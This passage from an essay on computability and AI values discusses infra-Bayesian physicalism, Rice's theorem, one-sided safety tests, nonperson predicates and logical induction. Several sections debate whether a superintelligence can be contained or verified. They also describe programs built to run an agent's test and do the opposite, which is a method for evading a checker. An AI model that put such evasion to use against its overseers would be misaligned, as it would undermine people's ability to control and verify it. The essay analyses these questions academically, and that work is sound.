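This also covers imperfect records. Suppose the paper shows the correct bit with probability 0.9, as it would if a device copied the bit 80% of the time and tossed a coin the other 20%. For a single program with two possible outputs, the highest probability that it is not realised is $1 - d$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions over histories (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities). Here $d = \frac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8$, so $p$ goes unrealised with probability at most 0.2. If the hypothesis contains $p = q$, the same is true of $q$.

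The table shows which assignments remain open if the paper shows 0, for several hypotheses.

| What the hypothesis contains | Open assignments | $p$ realised? | $q$ realised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper shows $p$'s output | 00, 01 | yes | not necessarily |
| The same, and $p = q$ | 00 | yes | yes |
| The same, and $q$ outputs the opposite of $p$ | 01 | yes | yes |
| $p = q$, and the paper has nothing to do with either | 00, 11 | not necessarily | not necessarily |

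### Sameness relative to a hypothesis

These examples suggest treating two programs as the same relative to a hypothesis if they have the same output in every assignment the hypothesis allows. Any history that realises one of them then also realises the other. This criterion is an inference from the formalism, not a definition that Kosoy and Appel give.

This notion of sameness lies between textual and fully extensional. Two programs with very different texts can be the same relative to a hypothesis, but two programs with the same output count as the same only if the hypothesis contains that fact. A fully extensional notion would be useless for programs without inputs, because all programs that output 0 would count as the same. Running a program that just prints 0 would then realise a search through a billion numbers that also ended in 0.

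The relation that matters to the agent is broader than sameness. In the third row of the table, running $p$ realises $q$ even though they never have the same output. The relation can also hold in only one direction. If $p$ outputs a digit and the hypothesis contains the fact that $q$ outputs whether that digit is even, then running $p$ realises $q$, but running $q$ alone need not realise $p$.

In the extreme case, the hypothesis settles $q$'s output. Every assignment it allows then gives $q$ the same output, so $q$ is realised in every history, even one in which nothing happens. Kosoy accepts this and has said that the universe is always running 2 + 2. An agent that knew every program's output would have to count every program as realised. In this theory, asking whether a program is running therefore makes sense only if the agent doesn't already know its output.

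### Sorting as a family of programs

Since the programs take no input, running A on 3, 1, 2 and running A on 2, 1 are different programs, and no single program computes the sorting function. An agent that values sorting has to value a family of programs $A(l)$, one for each list $l$. In the original theory this family is finite, so the lists have a maximum length, though Kosoy later proposed a way to allow infinitely many programs.

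Infra-Bayesian physicalism treats the five sorting programs differently from an extensional valuation. The textbook proofs show that $A(l) = B(l)$ for every list, so a hypothesis can contain these equalities before the agent has sorted anything. Under such a hypothesis, running insertion sort on a list also realises merge sort on that list. The same holds for C.

D sorts every list that anyone could store, so a hypothesis can contain $D(l) = A(l)$ for all of those lists. Running D on one of them then counts as sorting it, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true. The agent still doesn't know whether D computes the sorting function, but its loss no longer depends on the answer.

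Valuing merge sort itself is harder for the agent. It could name programs that output the list of comparisons A makes on each $l$, but those comparisons follow from $l$ and the correct order of its entries. If the hypothesis contains the rule for deriving them, running B on $l$ also realises the record of A's comparisons. The more the agent knows about a method, the more easily another method counts as carrying it out.

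All of these verdicts depend on the equalities in the hypothesis, which the theory does not supply. The bridge transform only uses them to determine which programs are realised. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide in general which programs agree with A on every list, and even for a finite set of programs the agent still has to work out which equalities hold.

### Programs that never halt

An assignment gives an output to every program, including those that never halt. When Filan asked about this, Kosoy said she and Appel had worried about it at first but then realised it did not matter. If a program never halts, nobody will ever have evidence about its output, so the agent remains uncertain about it.

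This reply works well for E, which searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture before sorting anything. If the conjecture is true, E never halts, and any output that an assignment gives to $E(l)$ is made up. But a machine that runs E for a year is in the same state whatever output is assigned, so it does not realise $E(l)$. The agent can conclude that E has sorted nothing so far without knowing whether E halts.

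We can prove that if E ever returns an answer, it is the sorted list. In the 2025 revision of the theory, an assignment's entry for a program means that if the program halts, this is its output. So a hypothesis can contain $E(l) = A(l)$ even if E never halts, and running A on a list would then realise E on it. This does no harm if the agent only wants lists to be sorted, because running A sorts them.

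It matters more if the agent cares about something that happens during an endless computation, such as the experiences of a simulated person. Such a computation has no output for the physical world to depend on, so the agent would have to name other programs, such as "simulate this person for $n$ steps and return the state", for each $n$ it cares about.

### Naming the valued programs

Someone also has to write down the loss, which can refer to computations only by naming programs. Kosoy told Filan that an infra-Bayesian physicalist agent that wants paperclips must first choose a model of physics in which one can define a paperclip. It then values the computations that simulate a world with many paperclips, and does not distinguish between a paperclip and a simulation of one.

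Kosoy and Appel work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Suppose an agent wants gliders, small patterns that move across the grid. The agent's loss is defined using programs that compute a cell's state $t$ steps later from the earlier states of the cells that can affect it. A stretch of the grid's history counts as real if these programs are realised and their outputs match it.

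Diamonds are harder to define, because we could use either their chemical properties or their molecular structure in quantum mechanics. The two definitions may agree in our universe but differ in others. Kosoy and Appel say the choice is a matter of definition, with no single right answer. They suggest that human values might similarly rest on an implicit theory of people in our brains.

The loss therefore still depends partly on the text of programs. A loss that names merge sort and one that names insertion sort agree only under hypotheses that contain $A(l) = B(l)$. This is a smaller problem than it was for lists of valued texts, because the agent doesn't need to anticipate every rewrite. Any equality it learns between the named program and another program extends the value to the other program. But the agent still needs to name at least one program that computes what it cares about, which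 is easy for sorting but which nobody knows how to do for pain.

### Programs an agent wants not to run

In the original theory, a hypothesis can establish that a program is realised but never that it is not, which is a serious defect for an agent that wants to prevent a computation. If the bridge transform allows a triple $(\gamma, \alpha, w)$, it also allows the triple with $\alpha$ replaced by any subset that still contains $\gamma$. This is because shrinking $\alpha$ only makes the second condition delete more cases, and a hypothesis that contains a distribution also contains every smaller one.

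Suppose an agent has a loss of 1 if $q$ is realised and 0 otherwise. Even if the agent runs nothing, the bridge transform allows the possibility that $q$ is realised. The agent considers the worst case, so its loss is always 1 and its actions make no difference. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that a loss never goes up when more facts become manifest, which they call the monotonicity principle.

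Filan illustrated the problem to Kosoy with two programs, one a happy person and the other a person who wishes they did not exist. An agent that obeys the principle cannot want the first to run and the second not to run. For such an agent, the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and creating another, disconnected world never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this odd and suggest several responses, including that humans are not perfect physicalists, that something is wrong with the formalism, and that we should accept the consequences.

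The principle arises because a more detailed description of physics can reveal more computations. Suppose a machine computes $p$'s output, tosses a coin, and writes the output on paper if the coin lands heads and the opposite bit if it lands tails. If the hypothesis describes only the paper, it assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 whatever $p$ outputs, so $p$ need not be realised. If it also describes the coin, the paper and the coin together determine $p$'s output, so $p$ is certainly realised. An agent that concluded from the paper alone that $p$ was not running would be wrong.

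The 2025 revision, based on Kosoy's later notes, removes the principle and introduces a conservative bridge transform, which starts from the members of the original transform that leave as many assignments open as possible. In effect, a program runs only if something in the hypothesis requires it to. If someone writes $p$'s output on paper and the hypothesis leaves $q$ open, $q$ is now definitely not realised, so an agent with a loss of 1 if $q$ is realised has a loss of 0. An agent can now want one program to run and another not to.

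The revision also states directly what a belief about realised computations must look like. It is a set $\Theta$ of distributions over pairs $(\gamma, \alpha)$, in which $\gamma$ always belongs to $\alpha$ and which still contains the result of replacing assignments by any rule $s$ and deleting the cases that fall outside $\alpha$. Kosoy describes two consequences:

- If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, one runs exactly when the other does.
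- If $p$'s output determines whether $q$ runs, then $p$ runs.

Both follow from the fact that if $\Theta$ allows $(\gamma, \alpha)$, it allows $(\gamma', \alpha)$ for every $\gamma'$ in $\alpha$. Suppose $p$ and $q$ have the same output in every assignment that $\Theta$ allows. They then have the same output throughout $\alpha$, so if $\alpha$ settles one, it settles the other. Now suppose a machine runs $q$ exactly when $p$ outputs 1. If $\alpha$ contained one assignment in which $p$ outputs 0 and another in which it outputs 1, $\Theta$ would allow both with the same $\alpha$. But whether $q$ runs depends only on $\alpha$, so $q$ would have to run in both cases or in neither, which is a contradiction. So $\alpha$ must settle $p$'s output. The proof uses only equivalence according to the hypothesis, so "logically equivalent" has to mean that here, and the revision keeps the relative notion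 of sameness.

A drawback of the revision is that a stronger hypothesis or a more detailed description of physics can add possibilities to the bridge transform, which never happens in the original theory. In the coin example, $p$ is definitely not realised under the description that mentions only the paper, but definitely realised under the one that includes the coin. Kosoy and Appel considered a simpler change of this kind in 2021 and expected it to make learning harder. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle reflects a real limit on agents, which can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one is not.

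### Learning the equalities

An agent can learn which programs agree by running them, but this may carry out computations it wants to avoid. Kosoy's notes describe an agent that first experiments on a simulator and then writes a program to control its actions. With enough computing power, it can learn facts about halting computations, but only if it ignores the side effects of its experiments, including any loss they cause. The 2025 revision likewise suggests that an agent may have to tolerate unwanted computations on one trusted computer.

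The agent also cannot apply the definition by brute force. Ten programs that each output one bit have 1,024 possible assignments of outputs, so there are $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, sets $\alpha$ of assignments. Kosoy told Filan that how hard it is to compute a good policy depends on the agent's prior, the weights it gives to hypotheses in advance. For some priors the problem has no computable solution. For very simple ones ordinary agents can solve it quickly, but there is no general theory yet of what happens with Knightian uncertainty.

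### Does a proof change what has run?

The main objection to this notion of sameness is that learning $p = q$ seems to change what has already happened. Suppose $q$ is a painful computation, and the agent's loss is 1 if $q$ is realised and 0 otherwise. On Monday someone runs $p$, and the agent's hypothesis leaves $q$ open, so according to the revised theory $q$ is not realised and the loss is 0. On Tuesday the agent proves that $p = q$, and the loss becomes 1. It is hard to believe that a proof on Tuesday could determine whether anyone was in pain on Monday.

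This objection is weaker against the original theory, because before the proof it already allows that $q$ may be realised. The proof only rules out the possibility that $q$ is not realised. But the theory cannot represent an agent that wants $q$ not to run, which is the case that makes the objection pressing.

One reply is that a history includes all of time, so it includes the proof. Suppose one sheet of paper shows $p$'s output and another shows whether $p$ and $q$ agree. If the sheets show "0" and "same", the only open assignment of outputs to $p$ and $q$ is 00, and if they show "0" and "different", it is 01. Either way $q$ is realised, even under a hypothesis that does not contain $p = q$. A world where someone runs $p$ and proves $p = q$ therefore differs physically from one where nobody finds the proof, and it contains enough information to determine $q$'s output.

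Kosoy and Appel suggest that there may be a sense in which realisation is objective, though they would like a more formal theory of it. They reason that an agent that learns a hypothesis is part of the universe, so the hypothesis is now manifest in the physical world, and another agent that knows this should agree. This makes it easier for agents to agree about which computations have run, but whether there was pain on Monday still depends on Tuesday's proof.

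One could instead say that the agent was mistaken on Monday. On this view $q$ was realised all along, and the proof only revealed it. But then we need a hypothesis that correctly determines which programs are realised. It would have to contain the equalities between programs without settling their outputs, because every program is realised according to the hypothesis that contains every mathematical truth. For families such as $A(l)$ and $B(l)$ this is natural, since we can prove that they agree on every list without computing any of the outputs. For two one-bit programs with nothing else in common, it is unclear whether such a hypothesis should contain the equality, and the theory gives no rule for deciding.

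An agent that has to act can take the possibility that $p = q$ into account in advance. Suppose its prior gives weight ½ to a hypothesis that contains $p = q$ and weight ½ to one that leaves $q$ open. The theory applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately and then averages, so running $p$ has a loss of ½ on Monday, and the agent can be cautious about running it without knowing that $p = q$. If the agent proves the equality on Tuesday, it learns that the worse hypothesis was right, just as it might learn that a medicine was harmful.

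But this works only for equalities to which the agent gives some weight. Kosoy recommends a prior that favours simple hypotheses, modelled on one that covers every computable hypothesis. Such a prior would give some weight to any equality a program can state. The full version is uncomputable, so an agent with limited time must use a smaller prior that leaves some equalities out. Someone could then obfuscate the painful program and run the result. If the agent's hypotheses don't connect the two programs, its loss is the same as if nothing painful had run.

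## Does an agent need a verdict on every program?

The dilemma in the first section depends on the assumption that an agent can use a criterion only if some procedure gives the right verdict on every program. Rice's theorem shows that no such procedure exists for an extensional criterion, unless every program satisfies the criterion or none does. But the agent may not need such a procedure. What it has to recognise depends on whether it writes its programs, comes across them, or gets them from someone who wants to deceive it.

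### Programs the agent writes

An agent that wants sorting done needs only one sorting program. It can write a textbook algorithm and check the proof that it sorts correctly. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the agent never has to judge a program it didn't choose.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend this approach for AI. They start with a finite set of models that provably have a desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Every model built from these has the property. For sorting, we could start with A and allow one operation, which puts the instruction "reverse the list" in front of a program. Reversing a list does not change its sorted version, so this gives infinitely many programs that provably sort. It leaves out infinitely many other sorting programs, but an agent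 that writes its own programs doesn't need them.

Each operation needs its own proof, because combining programs can change what they do. Franco and Gershenson (2026) point out in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. Similarly, neither a program that sorts lists into descending order nor one that reverses them sorts every list into ascending order, but running the first and then the second does.

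An agent may also be unable to write the program it wants, even if that program is very short. Suppose that, for a given machine $M$ and input $x$, it wants a program that prints 1 if $M$ halts on $x$ and 0 if not. Either "print 1" or "print 0" is right, but no procedure can pick the right one for every $M$ and $x$, because it would decide the halting problem.

### Programs the agent finds

Rice's theorem implies that every recogniser fails on some program, but not that it fails on the programs people actually write. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet we can prove Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers routinely predict what a particular program will do, and CSER says it takes deliberate effort to write one whose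 outcome is unpredictable in principle.

That last claim is too strong. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), the paper that CSER was answering, discusses the search for busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, among all machines with the same number of states. To identify one, we have to know which of its rivals halt. The paper reports that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever but that nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. These machines turn up when one lists all the small machines, and nobody had designed them to be difficult.

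If someone offers the agent a program it can't judge, the agent can decline. A program that is already running is a harder case, because leaving it alone is also a choice. If the computation might be painful, the agent risks allowing pain by doing nothing, or stopping something harmless by intervening.

### Programs built against the agent's test

Anyone who has the text of the agent's test can write a program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. The failures that Rice's theorem guarantees therefore need not be rare, because people can produce them on purpose.

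The agent still has two defences. It can refuse every program that it cannot prove to be acceptable, so a deceptive program would only be refused. It can also limit how long programs may run, because a deceptive program of this kind has to run the agent's test and so needs at least as much time as the test does. Melo and colleagues conclude that checking any computer requires a bigger one, and checking that one requires a bigger one still.

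The time limit protects the agent only on inputs it can try. A program can misbehave on a single secret 128-bit key without running the test, and no feasible number of trial runs will find the key.

### One-sided tests

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) states the general limit that no analysis of what arbitrary programs do can be sound (never wrong when it certifies a program), complete (able to certify every program that has the property) and decidable (certain to finish) all at once. A one-sided test gives up completeness, so it certifies some programs and leaves the rest unjudged. An unjudged program may still have the property.

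If an agent wants sorting to happen, it can run only programs that such a test certifies as sorting programs. If it wants to prevent some computation, it can run only programs that the test certifies as *not* carrying it out. In both cases, the agent treats an unjudged program as if it had failed.

Suppose a program is safe if it never performs a certain harmful operation on any input. A search can eventually confirm that a program is unsafe by running it on more and more inputs for longer and longer. No search can confirm every safe program, because the program "run $M$ on $x$, then do the harmful thing" is safe exactly if $M$ never halts on $x$, and no search can confirm every case of non-halting. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends this asymmetry from the function a program computes to everything an observer could see it do, including the operations it performs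 and the material it publishes along the way.

### Nonperson predicates

Yudkowsky's December 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates* proposed a one-sided test for a case where a mistake would be terrible. An AI that lives among people will look for accurate models of them, and the most accurate model of a person may be a simulation so detailed that it is itself a person. The AI might consider millions or even trillions of such models and delete each one when its predictions fail, which Yudkowsky compares to mass killing.

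Yudkowsky's test, a nonperson predicate, returns 1 for every person and may return either 0 or 1 for everything else. A 0 therefore guarantees that the model is not a person, but a 1 does not show that it is one. The AI would run only models that get a 0. He thought that designing such a test requires, in principle, only enough understanding to know when a process is definitely not conscious, not a full explanation of consciousness.

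If several such tests never return 0 for a person, a 0 from any one of them is enough to show that a program isn't a person, so each new test lets through more harmless programs. But one faulty test makes the whole collection unreliable. If each test has a 1% chance of being faulty, a collection of ten has up to a 10% chance of containing a faulty one.

The test that always returns 1 meets the definition, but it would forbid every program. Yudkowsky said he had no nontrivial test to offer. He hoped that a quick test would clear most of the models an AI needs, so that the AI would need more specific tests only when modelling people.

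Even an ideal test must forbid some harmless programs. For any polynomial equation with integer coefficients, there is a program that searches for a whole-number solution and simulates a person if it finds one. If the equation has no solution, the program does nothing but arithmetic forever. A test that returned 0 for every nonperson would return 0 for this program exactly when the equation has no solution, and so would decide which equations have solutions. The negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem is that no program can do this. The argument assumes that some program would be a person and that a program that only tries numbers in an equation would not be. It doesn't assume that personhood depends only on the function a program computes.

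An AI would lose nothing by rejecting programs like these, since it has no use for them. The harmful losses are near the boundary. On LessWrong, a forum that now hosts the post, commenter bogdan butnaru notes that the test must also pass some very complex programs, such as acceptable models of humans or of future versions of the AI. If the test passed calculators and weather models but no useful model of a human, the AI would be poor at predicting the people around it.

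Commenters raised several other objections:

- Why must the builders solve this problem, instead of leaving it to the AI? Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to work out what consciousness is without simulating anything conscious along the way.
- Personhood may be a matter of degree. One commenter cares less about a dog than about a human, and less still about a fly. The test could then certify that a program's moral weight is below some limit, but someone would have to choose the limit.
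- An AI that may not consider certain hypotheses might reason badly. Others replied that any real reasoner considers only a tiny part of the possible hypotheses, and that the ban could apply to running a model and not to reasoning abstractly about it. Such reasoning would itself have to pass the test.
- The test might create a person while evaluating a program. This is a serious problem for tests that work by running the program, but not for those that only inspect its text.

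The last objection also applies whatever other computation an agent wants to prevent. The agent cannot run a program to find out whether it carries out that computation, because running it could do so.

### Can harmful machines be recognised?

A similar dispute concerns machines that might harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues argue from four premises that no procedure can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human.

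1. The machine runs a program $R$ on an input $D$ that describes the state of the world, and the output determines how the machine acts.
2. $R$ can simulate any Turing machine, and $D$ can include any input for one.
3. The language of $R$ contains an operation that harms humans and takes a finite time.
4. A control strategy contains the machine only if it blocks every harmful run and allows all the others.

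The proof adapts the "run $M$, then sort" construction, replacing sorting with a harmful operation. The program takes a Turing machine and an input for it, runs the machine on that input in isolation and, if the machine halts, carries out the harmful operation.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that every powerful machine is impossible to contain. CSER replies that engineers study particular programs, but this is not enough by itself, because the proof uses a single fixed program whose behaviour varies with its input. A better reply to the second premise is that a machine that can simulate every program need not let the result of a simulation decide whether it does harm. An interpreter that runs any program and only displays the result is universal, and if it has no access to the harmful operation, it does no harm on any input. CSER also argues that engineers could build an AI that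 does not execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program too, and we don't usually conclude that people are unpredictable in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricting programs and inputs, because they think a machine needs a general-purpose language and the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER answers that the problems we want solved are not arbitrary. Neither side proves its case. Whether a restricted machine can be useful enough is an engineering question that computability theory does not answer.

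The fourth premise is also stronger than safety requires. A strategy that blocks every run it cannot certify never permits harm, though it also blocks harmless runs. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods exist, but with an error rate that is always positive, even if it can be arbitrarily small. If the test is one-sided, all of those errors can fall on harmless programs.

They also use Rice's theorem to argue that we may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that the theorem does not cover every trait. He defines a trait as any set of Turing machines. He calls a trait semantic if it is extensional and syntactic otherwise, so his "syntactic" traits include those that depend on the method as well as those that depend on the text.

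Fox proves that if some machine has a trait with a computable time limit, the trait is not extensional. This is because every function a program computes is also computed by slower and slower programs, some of which exceed the limit. He conjectures that intelligence and morality both have such limits. We would have been much less impressed by ChatGPT if it had taken a year to answer each question. An autonomous bus full of schoolchildren may have less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car, and a machine that nearly always deliberates for too long to act should not count as moral. If these conjectures are right, Rice's theorem does not apply to these traits, and Fox concludes that they may be decidable.

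He is right about Rice's theorem, but a time limit does little to make such traits decidable. Suppose a machine is moral only if it answers within a time limit and never recommends a certain atrocity on any input. Suppose some program $p$ is moral and would still be moral if it ran slightly slower. As in the earlier argument about polynomial time, we can write a program that recommends the atrocity if $M$ halts on $x$ within $n$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the program's input, and otherwise does what $p$ does. This program answers on time, and it is moral if and only if $M$ never halts on $x$, so morality is undecidable on this definition.

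Fox also offers a criterion for when a non-extensional trait is undecidable, but it applies only if the trait includes every program for at least one function. No trait with a time limit does, because the limit excludes the slow programs for each function. His criterion therefore cannot settle whether any of the traits he conjectures to have time limits is undecidable.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that Rice's theorem applies to agents that interact with their surroundings. It treats an agent as computing a function from a task and some random numbers to the full record of the interaction, including everything the agent visibly does along the way. Any nontrivial trait that depends only on this function is therefore undecidable. But if the record also shows how long each answer took, running an unrelated computation first changes the record, and the usual proof fails for the reason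 Fox gives.

For any clocked program, the time limit helps answer a question about a single input, because we can run the program on that input in isolation and observe the result.

### Machines built to halt

Melo and colleagues propose that AI systems should always halt. A feed-forward neural network always halts because it carries out a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. If its inputs have a fixed length, we can in principle check its output on every input, as with circuits, but for 1,000-byte inputs this would take about $10^{2408}$ runs.

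They suggest an easier method that avoids judging the network. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with one known to be acceptable. With the sorting programs, the agent can run D on a list and check that the result is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the original. If the result passes, the agent returns it, and otherwise it sorts the list with A. The combined program sorts every list whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the agent can use D without a verdict on it. The same method works for E if we stop E after a set time, though the agent is then in practice running A.

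Writing a judge is much harder for most tasks than for sorting, and Melo and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty. The judge also can check an output only after the computation has taken place. It can stop a machine from acting on a bad answer, but it can't help an agent that wants to prevent the computation itself.

Loops can bring undecidability back. A language model writes until it produces a marker that ends the text. It may never produce one, so developers set a maximum length. If someone runs the model repeatedly as an agent, the outer loop may still go on forever, and judging single outputs does not cover the whole run. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter for the entire system, or a final state that the system must reach and cannot leave.

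The journal version of their paper is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Halting alone does not resolve it, because it is undecidable whether a program that always halts sorts every list. The inputs must also have a limited length. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that a similar limit applies to hardware. No algorithm, he argues, can certify safe behaviour infallibly, completely and quickly over all finite machines. His argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. Each machine is finite, as each list is, but there is no limit on their size.

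Franco and Gershenson consider an agent made of a fixed language model and a general-purpose computer. They show that no algorithm can predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limiting the model's context, the values it handles and its running time makes the question decidable but PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest questions answerable with a polynomial amount of memory. Those questions include all of NP and coNP. So the case for machines that halt is sound if their inputs are also limited, but the check this makes possible is still impractical in general.

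### Must a value be recognisable?

An agent that relies on one-sided tests will fail to recognise many programs that compute the function it values. One reply is that its value is still well defined. D either sorts every list or does not, so $V(D)$ is 1 or 0 whether or not anybody finds out. People also value things they cannot always check. A mother whose son lives in a distant country may want him to be happy, not just to send cheerful letters. A utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences without claiming that anyone can calculate them all.

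The counter-reply is that a value must be able to guide choice. If an agent would act the same way whatever function its programs computed, it is hard to see what would make sorting, rather than something else, the thing it valued. Fox argues similarly about the bus that moral principles do not improve a machine's conduct if it can never apply them in time.

The counter-reply is plausible, but it requires only that a value guide some choices, and Rice's theorem does not prevent that. An agent that values sorting has a reason to run A instead of a program that loops forever, and a reason to seek a proof or refutation of Goldbach's conjecture before it chooses between D and E. It can also make some choices about D and E without a verdict on either program. Because exactly one of them sorts, it can start both if it wants at least one sorting program to run and doesn't mind what else runs, and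 it should start neither if it wants no sorting program to run.

Some values don't meet even this weaker demand. Suppose an agent believes only what Peano arithmetic (PA) proves, and values only the sorting programs that PA cannot prove to be sorting programs. If PA is consistent, such programs exist, and one of them is the program that looks for a proof of 0 = 1 before it sorts. But PA cannot prove that any particular program is among them, because a proof that PA fails to prove something would show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. So the agent can rule out A, but it can never knowingly choose a program it values.

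This value is not extensional, since it distinguishes between programs that compute the same function. An agent that values a function and can name a program for it is always better off, because it can recognise at least that program and any others it can prove equivalent.

If the agent wants to prevent a computation, its value gives it much less guidance. It can refuse to run any program it has not certified on its own machines, but it cannot demand a certificate for a program on a stranger's computer. If it shuts down every program it can't judge, it will stop many harmless ones.

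## Can probabilities replace a verdict?

An agent that cannot determine whether a program computes the valued function can still value the program by the probability that it does. Suppose the agent gives sorting programs the value 1 and all others 0, and assigns probability 0.9 to a certain program being a sorting program. The program's expected value is then 0.9. The agent needs a probability for each program it must decide about, but not a general procedure for recognising sorting programs.

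### When is another check worth its cost?

Suppose someone offers the agent a fast but unfamiliar program $r$ to replace merge sort A. Using $r$ is worth 10 more than using A if $r$ sorts every list, and 40 less otherwise. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to $r$ sorting every list, the expected gain from using it is $10p - 40(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.8. For $p = 0.9$ the expected gain is 5.

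The agent could first pay 1 for a check that never rejects a sorting program and catches any other program half the time. If $r$ fails the check, the agent uses A. The expected gain is then $0.9 \cdot 10 - 0.05 \cdot 40 - 1 = 6$, so the check is worth making. If $r$ passes, the probability that it sorts rises to about 0.947. A second, independent check of the same kind would save an expected $0.053 \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot 40 \approx 1.05$, slightly more than it costs. If $r$ passes again, a third would save only about 0.54. The agent should therefore make at most two checks and use $r$ if it passes both.

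A conclusive check, such as a proof or a counterexample, would be worth up to 4 at the start. But the agent can't know in advance how much work the check will take, because a search for a proof may never end. For D, the check requires settling Goldbach's conjecture.

### What do passed tests establish?

The simplest check is to run $r$ on random lists and compare its answers with A's, counting a run as a failure if it exceeds a time limit. Let the error rate be the probability that $r$ fails on a list drawn from some fixed distribution. If the error rate is at least $\varepsilon$, the probability that $r$ passes $m$ independent tests is at most

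$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

This is at most $\delta$ when $m \ge \ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. An agent that sees $r$ pass that many tests can conclude, with confidence $1-\delta$, that $r$'s error rate is below $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes 2,996 tests. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.0001 raises the number only to 9,211, while reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.000001 with the original $\delta$ raises it to about three million.

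A confidence of 95% means that a program with an error rate of 0.001 or more would pass the tests at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that $r$ is good with probability 0.95. Suppose that 99 in every 100 programs offered to the agent have an error rate of 0.001 and the other one sorts perfectly. About five of the 99 will pass, as will the perfect one, so only about one in six of the programs that pass is good. To calculate the probability that $r$ is good, the agent needs a prior probability as well as the test results.

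The tests also measure agreement only under the chosen distribution. D sorts every list that a computer could store, so its error rate on such lists is 0, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true. D will pass 2,996 tests, or three million, but may still compute a different function from A.

Including longer lists in the distribution would not help. For any distribution over lists, the lists longer than some length have a total probability below $\varepsilon$. A program that sorts the shorter lists and reverses the longer ones has an error rate below $\varepsilon$ but fails on infinitely many lists.

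Passing a test should not raise the agent's probability that D sorts, because D was certain to pass whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true. The probability that D sorts is the probability that the conjecture is true. The testing bound doesn't give this probability either, because the roughly $2 \times 10^{18}$ even numbers that have passed are the smallest ones, not a random sample, and no distribution makes every whole number equally likely.

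### Probabilities for mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow an agent to be uncertain about what follows from its own beliefs. It requires that if $X$ implies $Y$, then $Y$ is at least as probable as $X$. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves Goldbach's conjecture, a coherent agent that is sure of PA's axioms must already be certain that D sorts.

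The alternative in "Logical Induction" is a market. Each statement of arithmetic has a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the price on a given day is the probability that the reasoner assigns that day. A theorem prover slowly publishes what it has proved. Traders, which are programs that run in polynomial time, buy and sell shares based on the prices. A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to what it could lose but none to what it could gain. If no such trader exploits the market, the sequence of prices is a logical inductor.

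Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices. Each day it combines more traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader and searches for prices at which that trader could gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices exist because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change.

### What a logical inductor learns about programs

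Suppose a fast procedure writes down, for each $n$, two programs $p_n$ and $q_n$ that PA can prove equivalent. As $n$ grows, the price on day $n$ of "$p_n$ and $q_n$ compute the same function" approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If the price were below 0.9 on infinitely many of these days, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 10 cents, and repeat this forever.

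For example, let $p_n$ search all PA proofs of at most $2^{2^n}$ characters for a proof of 0 = 1, return the list unsorted if it finds one, and otherwise sort it as A does. If PA is consistent, it can prove that each $p_n$ sorts, using a proof that carries out the whole search, but for $n = 10$ that proof would be too long for any computer to store. The inductor's prices approach 1 much sooner.

The price behaves differently for the single program from the section on checkable sameness, which searches more proofs as its input gets longer. PA cannot prove that this program always sorts and, if PA proves only true statements, cannot prove the opposite either. The price then converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. If it fell to 0, a trader could keep buying ever cheaper shares that PA could never prove worthless.

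*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts logical inductors with a market that pays only when someone proves a statement. Such a market would price provability, so if neither "this program sorts" nor "this program does not sort" can be proved, both should be worth nothing. A logical inductor's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1 in the limit, even if neither has a proof. An agent that values the function a program computes, rather than a proof about it, needs probabilities like these.

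For programs that may not halt, Garrabrant and colleagues prove three results about sequences that a fast procedure can write down:

- If every program in the sequence halts, the price on day $n$ of "the $n$th program halts" approaches 1.
- If PA proves of every program that it never halts, this price approaches 0.
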